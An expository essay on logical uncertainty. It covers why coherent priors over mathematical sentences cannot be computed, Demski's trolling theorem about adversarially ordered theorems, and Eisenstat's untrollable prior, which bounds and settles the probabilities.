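# Logical priors and the commitments of logically updateless agents

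## Uncertainty about mathematical facts and where a reasoner starts

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a person already knows, so thinking alone could remove it. For example, the definition of pi settles whether its 87,653rd digit is even or odd, and anyone with a computer can quickly find out which. Yet a person who has not done the calculation may reasonably bet at 50-50 odds that the digit is even. Logicians, statisticians and decision theorists have all worked on what makes such a bet reasonable, and they keep facing the awkward question of where the odds come from before any calculation.

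*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts uncertainty about mathematical facts with ordinary uncertainty, using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker knows exactly which program the computer runs. If a coin toss she did not see determined the input, she may be unsure of the output, and no amount of thought will tell her how the coin landed. If she knows the input, she may still be unsure because she has not worked out what the program does with it, for example when it computes the parity of a particular digit of pi. In that case, she can resolve her uncertainty by thinking.

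Mathematicians often judge how likely a mathematical claim is before they can settle it. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of pi about a one in ten chance, since nobody has the computing power to find it. He does this although the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often. Similarly, before trying any divisors, he would give a large number N about a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

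### Why the usual rules of probability forbid the bet

If A implies B, the rules of probability require A to be at most as probable as B, since B holds whenever A does. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even", and suppose that it is true. Then a calculation proves φ. A provable sentence follows from any sentence, so "1+1=2" implies φ, and a perfect Bayesian (someone whose degrees of belief always obey the rules of probability) must be at least as sure of φ as of "1+1=2". If the digit is odd, the same argument applies to "odd" and leaves no probability for "even". Either way, assigning φ a probability of one half breaks the rules. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

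These rules require what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and at least as confident in each consequence of a belief as in the belief itself. David Corfield's *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (2001) shows that this has odd results. If the trillionth digit of pi happens to be 9, the perfect Bayesian must prefer a bet that it is 9 to a bet, at the same odds, that it is from 0 to 8, though the second bet is surely the sensible choice for someone who doesn't know the digit. She must also have been as confident of Fermat's Last Theorem as of the axioms from which it follows, long before Andrew Wiles proved it.

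Leonard Savage, who helped build the modern theory of personal probability, pointed out that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. Ian Hacking took up the remark in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) and observed that the difficulty is entirely general, not specific to pi.

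A well-known argument counts against the obvious response, which is to drop the offending rule. Suppose that a person whose probability for a claim is p will pay anything under p dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. If her probabilities break the rules, someone can sell her a set of tickets that she considers good buys individually but that together lose her money in every possible case. This is called a Dutch book. Now suppose the digit is odd and she pays 49 cents for a ticket on "even". She loses 49 cents in every possible case, because the digit is even in none of them. As the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, the seller only needs to know a logical fact that the buyer doesn't to make a Dutch book of this kind.

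Hacking's solution was to count a case as possible if the person has not yet ruled it out, whether by looking or by reasoning. Someone who has not calculated the digit has ruled out neither "even" nor "odd", so for her the ticket is not a sure loss. Her probabilities are still constrained, however. If she gives a quarter to "even" and a quarter to "odd", she will sell a ticket on each for a little over 25 cents and then owe a dollar whether the digit is even or odd, and she can see that without calculating the digit. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this idea at length. His example is a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and must judge the formula (((p → q) → p) → p). She can reasonably start out unsure and grow surer as each of the four rows comes out true. Pettigrew still requires omniscience of ideal agents, those with no limits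 on computation or memory. For everyone else, Corfield argues that losing a bet to someone better informed does not show a person to be irrational, whether the bet concerns mathematics or the date of the next election.

All this permits the even-odds bet but gives no reason to prefer it. Someone who arbitrarily gave "even" 99% and "odd" 1% would pass the same test. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to Hacking's proposal and a similar later one, because relaxing the rules until a proof is found does not determine which probabilities to hold before then.

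### Axioms, theorems and undecidable sentences

Discussing this precisely requires a definition of proof. Axioms are sentences that a mathematician accepts without proof. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* emphasizes that a machine must be able to check every step. A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right value. A sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem, and a system is consistent if no sentence is both a theorem and refutable.

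The running example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual formal system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms state basic facts about adding one, addition and multiplication. The rest express induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that a formula of arithmetic can express, so there are infinitely many, but a program can check whether any given formula is one of them.

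If a program halts on every input, then for each input there is a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of what the program returns. Every claim of the form "the nth digit of pi is 7" is therefore either provable or refutable in PA, however large n is.

Other sentences have no proof and no refutation. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic has such sentences, which are called undecidable. If the axioms of PA are true, as nearly everyone assumes, then one sentence that is undecidable in PA is "PA is consistent", which becomes a claim about whole numbers once one encodes proofs as numbers. An undecidable sentence may still be knowable, because it is undecidable only relative to a particular system. Any such sentence becomes provable if it is added as an axiom. Less trivially, the ordinary axioms of set theory suffice to prove that PA is consistent.

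A program can list the theorems of PA, but no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is on the list. Someone who has searched for a proof for years without finding one therefore has no general method for telling whether a longer search would succeed or no proof exists.

### Coherence and conditioning

An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent, relative to PA, if it meets three conditions:

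- every theorem of PA has probability 1;
- every refutable sentence has probability 0;
- whenever PA refutes "φ and ψ", the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the probabilities of φ and of ψ.

Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that coherence is equivalent to distributing a total weight of 1 over worlds, where a world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that agrees with the axioms. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. All worlds agree about the theorems and the refutable sentences and differ only over undecidable ones. So a coherent reasoner can be unsure whether PA is consistent but, as Yuan remarks, not about a digit of pi.

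Such a reasoner learns by conditioning. On learning ψ she replaces her probability for φ by

P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ),

provided that P(ψ) is above zero. In terms of worlds, she throws out those in which ψ is false and scales up the rest until the weights again sum to 1. Suppose that she gives 0.8 to "PA is consistent", 0.5 to some other undecidable sentence φ, and 0.48 to both together. If she comes to accept that PA is consistent, her probability for φ rises to 0.48/0.8, which is 0.6.

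If ψ is a theorem, then P(ψ) is already 1, P(φ and ψ) equals P(φ), and conditioning on ψ leaves P(φ) unchanged. Cosma Shalizi's essay *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) uses this to argue against assigning probabilities to conjectures at all. If the conjecture or its negation is a theorem, its probability was 1 or 0 from the outset and there is nothing to learn. If the conjecture is undecidable, its probability may lie in between, but no theorem can change it. Shalizi concludes that the Bayesian agent is "a very, very bad formalization of a human mathematician".

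The argument is hard to answer as an objection to coherent probability, but human opinion plainly does move in the way it rules out. In a comment on Yuan's essay, Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan's recollection that experts had no settled view of the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture and gathered evidence for the broader one. Afterwards most of them believed both, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on Poincaré's conjecture itself. Shalizi would say that these experts were not using probability as mathematicians have understood the word since the 1930s. He is right that something has to be given up, and it is the requirement that beliefs be coherent at every moment. A limited reasoner will always assign some theorems a probability below 1, so coherence can be at most a condition that her beliefs approach as she keeps working.

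### Soon proved, proved late, never proved

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who on day n knows every theorem of PA whose proof takes at most n characters. Mathematical sentences then fall into three groups, depending on what the reasoner learns about them as the days pass.

For some sentences, a proof or refutation comes early, and the reasoner's initial probability then stops mattering. Corfield imagines someone who assigns probability 0.6 to "91 is prime". When she is reminded that 7 × 13 is 91, her probability falls to 0, as it would have if she had started at 0.2 or 0.95.

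PA settles the 10^100th digit of pi, so the reasoner will eventually know it, but no one will be alive by then. Until then, she has only her first opinions and the evidence from digits already computed. If she has a million digits, and each numeral appears about a tenth of the time, she has decent grounds for assigning each numeral a probability of 10%. Her first opinions affect how many digits she needs before she does so, and what probabilities she assigns before that. Her limit belief, meaning the probability she settles on after unlimited time, will be 1 or 0 for each numeral regardless of where she began. The influence of her first opinions is therefore temporary, though it may last longer than the solar system.

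No proof from the axioms will ever settle an undecidable sentence, but proofs still constrain what a reasoner can sensibly believe about it. Garrabrant and colleagues take two sentences φ and ψ such that PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither alone. A bettor who can buy ten $1 tickets on φ at 20 cents each, and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, pays $5 for a holding worth at least $10 in every world that fits the axioms, though no proof will ever show which tickets pay. So the two prices should add up to at least a dollar. The proofs may never determine how that dollar is divided between φ and ψ. Two reasoners can accept the same theorems, both end up coherent, and still assign "PA is consistent" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 forever.

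No program can separate the sentences with very long proofs from the undecidable ones, so a reasoner partway through her work often cannot tell whether her opinion about a given sentence is temporary or permanent.

### Two questions about starting points

A reasoner's starting point is whatever determines her first beliefs about mathematics. It may be a logical prior, a probability distribution over mathematical sentences that she holds before she knows their proofs. It may also be a weighted list of betting strategies. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues start from such a list, and an inductor's probabilities are the prices in a market where the strategies trade.

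The three groups of sentences suggest that, in the limit of long thought, roughly only beliefs about undecidable sentences still depend on the starting point. This is not much help to a reasoner who has to act at some finite time. By then, proofs have reached her in a particular order, and the sentences that matter to her may be about what other reasoners, who are also running long computations, will do.

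The other question concerns agents that keep acting on their early beliefs after they learn more. Suppose that an agent has not yet computed the 87,653rd digit of pi and assigns probability one half to its being even. Someone offers a deal under which the agent receives $3 if the digit is even and pays $1 if it is odd. The agent expects to gain a dollar on average, so it adopts the policy of keeping to the deal, where a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent will do for each thing it might later observe or compute. It then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. Nothing forces the agent to pay, and an agent that decides by its latest beliefs would keep the dollar because paying gains it nothing. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best by its original beliefs, whatever it has learned since, so it pays, even though it now knows that it assigned probability one half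 to a mathematical falsehood. This second question, the harder of the two, is whether further reflection could give the updateless agent a reason to stop paying, and how far that depends on its original beliefs.

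## How true theorems shown in a chosen order can mislead a computable prior

A reasoner who starts from a logical prior needs a rule that gives every mathematical sentence a probability before she has proved anything. Abram Demski proposed one in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). A random process writes sentences symbol by symbol, so short sentences come up more often than long ones. The reasoner keeps each sentence that is consistent with everything she has already kept and discards the rest. The process never stops, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that she eventually keeps it.

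For a prior about arithmetic, she can start the list with the axioms of PA. Suppose she then draws "PA is consistent". PA does not refute this sentence, so she keeps it, and its negation can no longer join the list. If the negation had come up first, she would have kept that instead. Her probability for "PA is consistent" is therefore roughly the chance that this sentence, or something that implies it, comes up before anything that contradicts it.

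Demski proves that these probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts the list, and the process draws every sentence again and again, so each theorem joins the list with probability 1. A refutable sentence never joins. If "φ or ψ" is on the list, "not φ" and "not ψ" cannot both join it, so φ or ψ eventually does. When PA refutes "φ and ψ", at most one of φ and ψ can join, so the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities.

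No program can tell in general whether a new sentence is consistent with the list, so Demski's program only approximates the prior. In each round it builds a fresh list until φ or its negation appears. After adding each sentence, it searches for a contradiction and removes that sentence if it finds one. The time limit on each search is fixed within a round and grows from round to round. A long enough search finds any contradiction, so the share of rounds that end with φ approaches φ's probability under the prior, though the reasoner never learns how close her current estimate is.

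### Why no computable prior is coherent

A prior is computable if some program takes any sentence and returns its probability after finitely many steps. For simplicity, I assume the program returns an exact fraction, but the arguments below also work with approximations if the bound of one half is raised slightly. No computable prior is coherent relative to PA, because such a prior would solve a problem that no program can solve.

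A separator would be a program that halts on every sentence, outputting "yes" if PA proves the sentence and "no" if PA refutes it. For undecidable sentences it could output either. No such program exists, even though separating theorems from refutable sentences looks much easier than deciding which sentences are theorems.

Suppose someone had a separator. She could use a standard programming trick to write a program, Contrary, that has access to its own text. Contrary runs the separator on the sentence "Contrary prints 0", then prints 1 if the separator outputs "yes" and 0 if it outputs "no". Contrary always halts, so PA proves what it prints. The sentence is therefore refutable if the separator outputs "yes" and a theorem if it outputs "no". The separator is wrong in both cases, so no separator exists.

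A coherent prior gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. If it were computable, a program could separate theorems from refutable sentences by checking whether each sentence's probability was above one half, which no program can do. So no coherent prior is computable, including Demski's 2012 prior. Demski's *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* points out that anyone who actually bets has to use a computable approximation.

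A computable prior can still respect part of logic. Truth tables settle in finite time whether one sentence follows from others by the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone, so a program can ensure that P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1 and that P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). Priors that meet such conditions are propositionally coherent. Demski's recipe yields one if the reasoner uses a truth-table check instead of the full consistency check. Every sentence that truth tables don't rule out then has a positive probability, so many theorems start with probability below 1.

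A reasoner with a computable prior is not certain of every theorem, so she can condition on a newly proved one and change her opinion of a conjecture. This avoids Shalizi's complaint about the Bayesian mathematician, that theorems could never change her mind because she was already certain of them all.

### The trolling theorem

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) considers a troll who knows a reasoner's prior and chooses which true theorems to show her and in what order. A prior is trollable if such a troll can push its probabilities up and down without limit. In the simplest version of the result, every computable, propositionally coherent prior that gives no theorem probability 0 is trollable on any sentence A to which it gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The essay credits this version mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*.

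The troll needs a theorem B for which P(B | A) is at most 1/2. Such a theorem always exists. If P(B | A) were above 1/2 for every theorem B, then every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given A, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by calculating P(· | A) and comparing it with 1/2, which is impossible. To find B, the troll lists theorems and calculates P(B | A) for each until it finds one that qualifies.

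He doesn't show her B. He shows her "A implies B", which in logic only excludes the case in which A is true and B is false. PA proves this sentence because it proves B. When she conditions on it, she throws out "A and not B" and keeps everything else, including all the cases in which A is false. The odds of A, that is P(A)/P(not A), become

P(A and B) / P(not A) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(not A),

which is at most half of what they were.

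Suppose P(A) = 0.5 and P(B | A) = 0.5. Before she sees the theorem, "A and B" has probability 0.25, "A and not B" has 0.25, and "not A" has 0.5. The theorem rules out "A and not B". The remaining probabilities sum to 0.75, of which A has 0.25, so A falls to 1/3. Her new probabilities are still computable and propositionally coherent, and they still give no theorem probability 0, so the troll can use them to search for another theorem that looks doubtful given A. If each such theorem exactly halves the odds of A, its probability goes from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9. After ten theorems in total, its odds are 1 to 1,024 and its probability is about 0.001.

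To push A back up, the troll treats "not A" the same way. He finds a theorem C with P(C | not A) at most 1/2 and shows her "not A implies C", which at least doubles the odds of A. Ten such theorems bring her probability for A back to 0.5, and another ten bring it to about 0.999. All thirty statements he showed her were theorems of PA.

Lowering the probability of A is partly a sensible reaction to a surprising consequence. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses the axiom of choice to show that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Some people trust the axiom less after seeing this. But in the troll's case B is true whether or not A is, and the reasoner lowers A only because she doesn't know that. Suppose she also gives B probability one half given "not A". If the troll now showed her B outright, she would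 rule out "not A and not B" as well, and A would return from 1/3 to 1/2. The troll lowers A by showing her only that A implies B, when he has proved B itself. A reader of Demski's essay suggested a similar remedy, in which the theorem-prover always follows a consequence of A with a matching consequence of "not A". The probability of A might then keep moving but would stay within bounds, though a troll need not follow this rule.

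### Conditioning on "PA proves B"

In Demski's own version, a reasoner who sees a proof of B conditions on the sentence "PA proves B" rather than on B itself. His *Naturalistic Logical Updates* gives a reason for doing so. A reasoner's own proof search is one computation among others, so the same search run on another machine should count for exactly as much. Both searches establish that a proof exists. She can then infer B because her prior assumes that whatever PA proves is true, a general principle that PA itself cannot prove. Demski again drew sentences at random and kept the consistent ones, now checking them against the laws of GLS, a provability logic that captures the principles that hold for provability in PA. A program can apply these laws in finite time, so the resulting prior is computable, but Demski left open whether its probabilities converge as proofs come in.

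A troll can stop the reasoner's probabilities from settling. A sentence is irrefutable if PA does not refute it. By the separation argument, there is a theorem B such that, given that A is irrefutable, the reasoner assigns probability at most one half to B being irrefutable. The troll shows her that PA proves "A implies B". If PA refutes A, then PA proves that A implies anything, so those cases lose no weight. If A is irrefutable, then B must be too, because a refutation of B combined with the proof of "A implies B" would refute A. So "A is irrefutable" loses at least half its weight, and its odds at least halve. The reasoner holds that anything true is irrefutable, so her probability for A can be no higher than her probability for "A is irrefutable" and is forced down as that falls.

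This troll is slightly more restricted than the earlier one, because he can move A both ways only if the reasoner thinks it possible that PA proves A and possible that PA refutes it. Demski shows that some undecidable sentences keep this status forever. Demski then takes any sequence of theorems and inserts extra ones at regular intervals. At the nth interval, the extra theorems at least halve the odds of each of the first n suitable sentences n times over, and then at least double them n times over. The reasoner still sees every theorem in the original sequence, which may include every theorem of PA, but some of her probabilities keep swinging ever closer to 0 and to 1, so they have no limit. Demski concludes that the trouble comes from combining a computable prior with conditioning, and that the choice between B and "PA proves B" affects only the details.

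*No Good Logical Conditional Probability* proves a related result without assuming computability. It shows that one cannot assign probabilities conditional on every consistent set of axioms, including infinite sets, so that only provable sentences get probability 1. The proof starts with a sentence s that the axioms leave open and keeps adding axioms of the form "s implies r", choosing each r so that the odds of s at least halve. After infinitely many additions, s must have probability 0 or 1, or have had it at the start, although neither set of axioms settles s. A commenter objected that a good prior need not condition on infinite sets that no program could list. That seems fair, but it doesn't help against Demski's troll, who uses only theorems and can find them with a program.

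### An agent that chooses its own order of proofs

An agent working alone also has to prove its theorems in some order, and that order may mislead it. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), Demski calls the troll "only a personification of a bad proof-order in an agent's internal theorem-prover". For example, an agent that wants to know whether A is true might reasonably spend a month deriving consequences of A. If it doesn't spend as long on the consequences of "not A", the theorems it proves can mislead its prior in the same way as the troll's.

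In the original proof, the troll searches for the theorems that do the most damage. The follow-up essay shows that he doesn't need to search, so the search in the original proof is no reason to hope that misleading orders are rare. He can list all the theorems of PA as B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, by any simple method, and show the reasoner "A implies B₁", then "A implies B₂", and so on.

Demski proves the result for reasoners who condition on provability. A short argument shows that the probability of A also goes to 0 for reasoners who condition on the theorems themselves. After n steps, the odds of A have shrunk by the factor P(B₁ and … and Bₙ | A). This factor never increases with n, so it converges either to 0 or to some positive number c. If it converges to c, then after finitely many steps it is below 2c. From then on, the reasoner, assuming A and the theorems so far, gives a probability above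 one half to all the remaining theorems together. Under those assumptions, each theorem has a probability above one half and each refutable sentence has one below, so a program could use these probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do this, so the factor goes to 0, and so does the probability of A.

So a single mechanical procedure works against every prior of this kind, and it doesn't depend on the prior's details. To keep the probability of A swinging forever, the troll only has to alternate long runs of consequences of A with long runs of consequences of "not A".

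Demski argues that trolls can also move the probabilities of sentences that a proof will later settle. For example, a reasoner who conditions a computable prior on theorems in a bad order can become 99.9% sure of the wrong value for the 10^100th digit of pi, and remain so until someone calculates the digit. The problem therefore can't be dismissed as one that affects only undecidable sentences, whose probabilities arguably don't matter much.

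### Why an earlier self approves

One could stop conditioning on theorems, but Demski hesitated because a reasoner planning ahead seems to have good reason to condition. Suppose tonight's proof search may prove "A implies B". This evening the reasoner gives probability 0.75 to the search succeeding, and 0.25 to the search succeeding and A being true. She has to decide now at what price, if the search succeeds, she will trade tickets that pay $1 if A is true. If she plans to keep her probability for A at 1/2, she will be willing to buy a ticket for 45 cents. By her present beliefs, she would then pay 45 cents with probability 0.75 and receive $1 with probability 0.25, an expected loss of almost 9 cents. The only price at which she expects no loss from either buying or selling is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3 of a dollar, which matches her probability for A conditional on the search succeeding. So if she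 could choose her updating rule this evening, she would choose conditioning.

This assumes that her behaviour after one result of the search doesn't affect what she receives after another. Demski explicitly makes an exception for logical counterfactual mugging, where the assumption fails because the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would have done if the mathematics had been different.

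A bookmaker can also make a sure profit from her if she plans to keep her probability for A at one half. This evening he buys a ticket from her for 33.3 cents that pays $1 if A is true, with his money back if the search fails. He also buys a ticket for 2.5 cents that pays 10 cents if the search fails. Both prices are fair by her own probabilities. If the search succeeds, he sells her an ordinary $1 ticket on A for 50 cents. The two tickets on A cancel out, even if nobody ever learns whether A is true, and he ends up about 14 cents ahead. If the search fails, he is 7.5 cents ahead. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) credits the philosopher David Lewis with proving in general that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit against anyone who plans to update by a rule other than conditioning.

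In *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, Demski applies Lewis's argument to the results of proof searches. When he argues about beliefs at a single moment, he assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. For the argument about updating, he has to let the bookmaker see what the agent's search finds and settle bets on it. He admits that his only justification for this is that it makes the argument work.

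An agent that updates by conditioning is vulnerable to trolls, but an agent that updates in some other way expects to do better by turning itself into one that conditions. Demski called this "concerning but not yet totally damning". Logical inductors avoid trolling, but according to a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, they are not exactly Bayesian.

The reasoner can consistently approve of her plan to condition and still be trolled. If each of the twenty theorems that took the probability of A from 0.5 down to 0.001 and back to 0.5 did exactly the minimum damage, she began by giving all twenty together a probability of 1 in 1,024. She therefore sees about a one in a thousand risk of being led through that swing, and each repetition makes the whole run about a thousand times less likely. Her plan is good if theorems arrive as often as she expects. But all twenty were certain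 to be true, and the troll could find them by calculation. Her approval is only as reliable as her prior, and no computable prior is right about all of PA.

### Taking account of who chose the proofs

Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski discussed the theorem, suggested that the reasoner's mistake is to ignore where her information comes from. If a stranger shows you ten red balls from a ball pit, you should conclude much less about the pit when he picked out red ones than when he drew blindly. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives a numerical version, in which someone flips a coin with a 99% chance of heads 10,000 times. A reporter can convince a trusting listener that the coin favours tails by truthfully mentioning only the hundred or so tails. A listener who knows the reporter's habit learns only that there were at least a hundred tails in 10,000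 flips, which is what such a coin would produce.

Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* supports the suggestion. It shows that Lewis's betting argument assumes that no two things a person might learn can both be true. Without this assumption, people who don't condition can avoid a guaranteed loss. The assumption holds when the reasoner learns whether tonight's search succeeded, but not when a troll shows her theorems, because the troll could have shown her "A implies B" or "A implies C", and both are true. So Lewis's argument at most supports conditioning on everything that happened, including the fact that the troll showed her this theorem at this point, and not on the theorem alone.

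*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* shows that a reasoner can't protect herself by predicting the troll's theorems, even if his list takes little compute and is easy to foresee. Demski had first hoped that a clever enough prior might be safe from any troll with less computing power than the reasoner. If she has watched the troll work through "A implies B₁" to "A implies B₅₀₀", she should be nearly sure that "A implies B₅₀₁" comes next, and a theorem she fully expects changes nothing. But to be safe, she would have to become sure of his theorems so quickly that the factors shrinking A's odds multiply to a positive number, and that number is the c that cannot exist. Her prior must be uncomputable or incoherent, or her predictions must never become fully confident about even a perfectly regular pattern. She can escape by proving each theorem before he shows it, as long as she doesn't take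 her order of proofs from him, but then her own order may mislead her. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) argues that selected evidence causes trouble for Bayesian reasoners in general.

The case against the reply still has a gap. The troll's method works because "A implies B" is certain to hold if A is false, so a reasoner who conditions on its truth multiplies the odds of A by the probability of B given A. But whether or not A is true, the troll could have shown her a different sentence. If he was about as likely to show her this one in either case, learning that he showed it barely changes the odds of A. Conditioning on the announcement can therefore succeed where predicting the theorems fails. Sam Eisenstat's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) uses this idea, although its prior treats the announcer as drawing sentences at random and not as a troll.

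## A prior that settles whatever the order of proofs

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes a prior due to Sam Eisenstat. It uses the random process of Demski's 2012 prior, except that the reasoner discards a sentence only if truth tables show it to be inconsistent with the sentences already on her list. Every sentence A has a positive weight m(A), its chance of coming up in a single draw, so the weights sum to 1.

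Eisenstat's new idea was to read the list as a sequence of events, in which the nth sentence is nature's nth announcement. "Nature" here means whatever supplies the reasoner with mathematical facts, which may be her own theorem-prover. When she hears A as the nth announcement, she conditions on "the nth announcement was A". The trollable reasoners conditioned on A itself, which in this setting means only that A appears somewhere on the list.

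To update, she writes the actual announcements at the top of the list and lets the random drawing continue from there. Her probability for A is then the chance that the continued list contains A.

Suppose that m(A) is 0.01 and m(not A) is 0.004. As long as the list leaves A open, each new entry is A or "not A" with probability at least 0.014. The chance that 500 further entries leave A open is therefore under one in a thousand. So this prior, unlike the 2012 one, guarantees that a program can calculate her probability for A to any accuracy, and that we can estimate in advance how far ahead it must look.

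### Why a troll cannot push a belief past its bounds

Suppose that the announcements so far leave A open, so that truth tables rule out neither A nor "not A". The next entry is a random draw from the sentences that are still allowed. Their weights sum to at most 1, so the chance that A comes next is

m(A) / (total weight of the allowed sentences) ≥ m(A).

The chance that A appears at some point is at least as large. The same goes for "not A", whose probability is at least m(not A). The list will contain exactly one of the two, so

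m(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − m(not A).

With the weights above, P(A) stays between 0.01 and 0.996 until the announcements settle A, whatever is announced and in whatever order, even if a troll who knows all the weights chooses the announcements. The troll of the trolling theorem needed only ten theorems to lower a conditioning reasoner's probability for A to 0.001, and could have lowered it further with more.

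His favourite theorem, "A implies B", still has some effect. Suppose that B and "not B" have weight 0.002 each, and ignore every other sentence. Before the announcement, A's probability is 0.01/0.014, or about 0.71. Afterwards there is a new way for A to fail, because an announcement of "not B" would now rule it out. If B comes first, the choice between A and "not A" is as open as before. A's probability is now

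(0.01 + 0.002 × 0.71) / (0.01 + 0.004 + 0.002 + 0.002) ≈ 0.63.

If the troll then announces B itself, "not B" drops out and A's probability returns to 0.71. If he instead holds B back and continues with "A implies B₂", "A implies B₃" and so on, A's probability falls further. The weights of "not B", "not B₂", "not B₃" and the rest pull it down, but they sum to less than 1, so A's own weight of 0.01 keeps that probability from approaching 0.

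### Why the beliefs settle

The bounds alone would allow P(A) to swing between 0.01 and 0.996 forever. Demski also proves that P(A) converges, and a commenter supplied a more careful version of one step in the proof.

Only finitely many sentences matter much. Let F be a finite set of sentences that includes A and has a total weight of at least 0.9999. The sentences outside F then have a total weight of at most 0.0001, a hundredth of A's weight. If the process keeps drawing, it draws A before any sentence outside F with a probability of about 99%. Drawing A settles whether it joins the list, because A joins unless the list already contradicts it. So, with a probability of about 99%, whether A joins depends only on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in F the announcements have not ruled out.

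If F has k sentences, there are at most 2^k such combinations. An announcement can rule combinations out but never bring one back, so the set of allowed combinations changes only finitely often. After the last change, her probability for A never again moves by more than about one percentage point. A larger F gives a smaller margin, so P(A) has a limit.

Suppose two reasoners with the same weights hear the same announcements in different orders. If the announcements together rule out some combination, then finitely many of them already do, and both reasoners eventually hear those. So they end up with the same allowed combinations for every F, and hence with the same limit.

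If nature eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limit is also coherent. Every theorem gets probability 1, and every refutable sentence gets 0 because nature announces its negation. When PA refutes "φ and ψ", the announcement of this keeps φ and ψ from both joining the list. *An Untrollable Mathematician* thus provides an algorithm whose probabilities converge and are coherent in the limit, which *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes as the goal for reasoners of this kind. No program can compute the limit, since no computable prior is coherent. A program can compute what the reasoner believes on any given day, but she has no general way to tell whether her beliefs will change again.

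The proof also limits how often a troll can move A by a large amount, since each large move uses up at least one combination, but the limit may be too high to matter in practice. F has to hold almost all the weight, so it may need thousands of sentences, and 10,000 sentences have 2^10,000 combinations. A troll can't lead Eisenstat's reasoner up and down forever, but could do so for a very long time. The bounds are also weak for most sentences. At most a hundred sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and for a long sentence with a tiny weight the permitted range runs from almost 0 to almost 1.

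### What the weights still decide

If PA proves or refutes A, the limit is 1 or 0 for every choice of weights. If A is undecidable, the limit can depend on the weights. She expects nature to announce either A or "not A" eventually, but if nature only announces theorems of PA, it never announces either. Her limit belief is the probability she gives to nature announcing A before "not A".

If only direct announcements of A and "not A" counted, this chance would be 0.01/0.014, or about 0.71. A second reasoner with the two weights swapped would settle near 0.29 after hearing the same theorems. Nature might also settle A indirectly, by announcing "A and C", or by announcing B when PA has already shown that B implies A. These possibilities change both figures, but their chances also come from the weights.

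Some of this influence is plainly arbitrary. If the weights come from a process that types symbols at random, "not A" is longer than A and will usually weigh less, so notation gives A an advantage. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (Appel, 2018) avoids this by requiring a sentence and its negation to have equal weights. That would put A at one half if only direct announcements counted, but equal weights are also a choice, and they leave the indirect announcements as they were.

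### Random announcements and missed patterns

The prior is a crude model of nature, because under it every announcement is a fresh draw from the same weights, apart from the consistency check. A reasoner who has heard "A implies B₁" through "A implies B₅₀₀" in order gives no special probability to "A implies B₅₀₁" as the next announcement. She doesn't notice that she is dealing with a troll. Her probabilities stay within their bounds anyway, but missing such patterns makes her slow to learn.

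Suppose that a program prints 0 or 1 for each input, and that nature has announced that it printed 1 for each of the first million inputs. Let H be the claim that it always prints 1. To keep the sum small, suppose that nature has also announced that H implies a 1 on the next input, and that only four sentences now matter, with equal weights: H, "not H", "the next output is 1" and "the next output is not 1". If H or "the next output is 1" comes first, the output is 1. If "the next output is not 1" comes first, it isn't. If "not H" comes first, the question is still open and the remaining two sentences decide it evenly. The probability of a 1 is therefore

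1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.625.

A million earlier outputs have given her little more than even odds. An ordinary Bayesian would give H credit for each correct prediction and by now be close to certain. Eisenstat's reasoner treats the announcements as random draws, which H did not predict. Each 1 raises H's probability only by removing one sentence that could have contradicted it. The full prior contains many other general claims, which would change the figure and might raise it a good deal, but *An Untrollable Mathematician* does not prove that the prior picks up such patterns.

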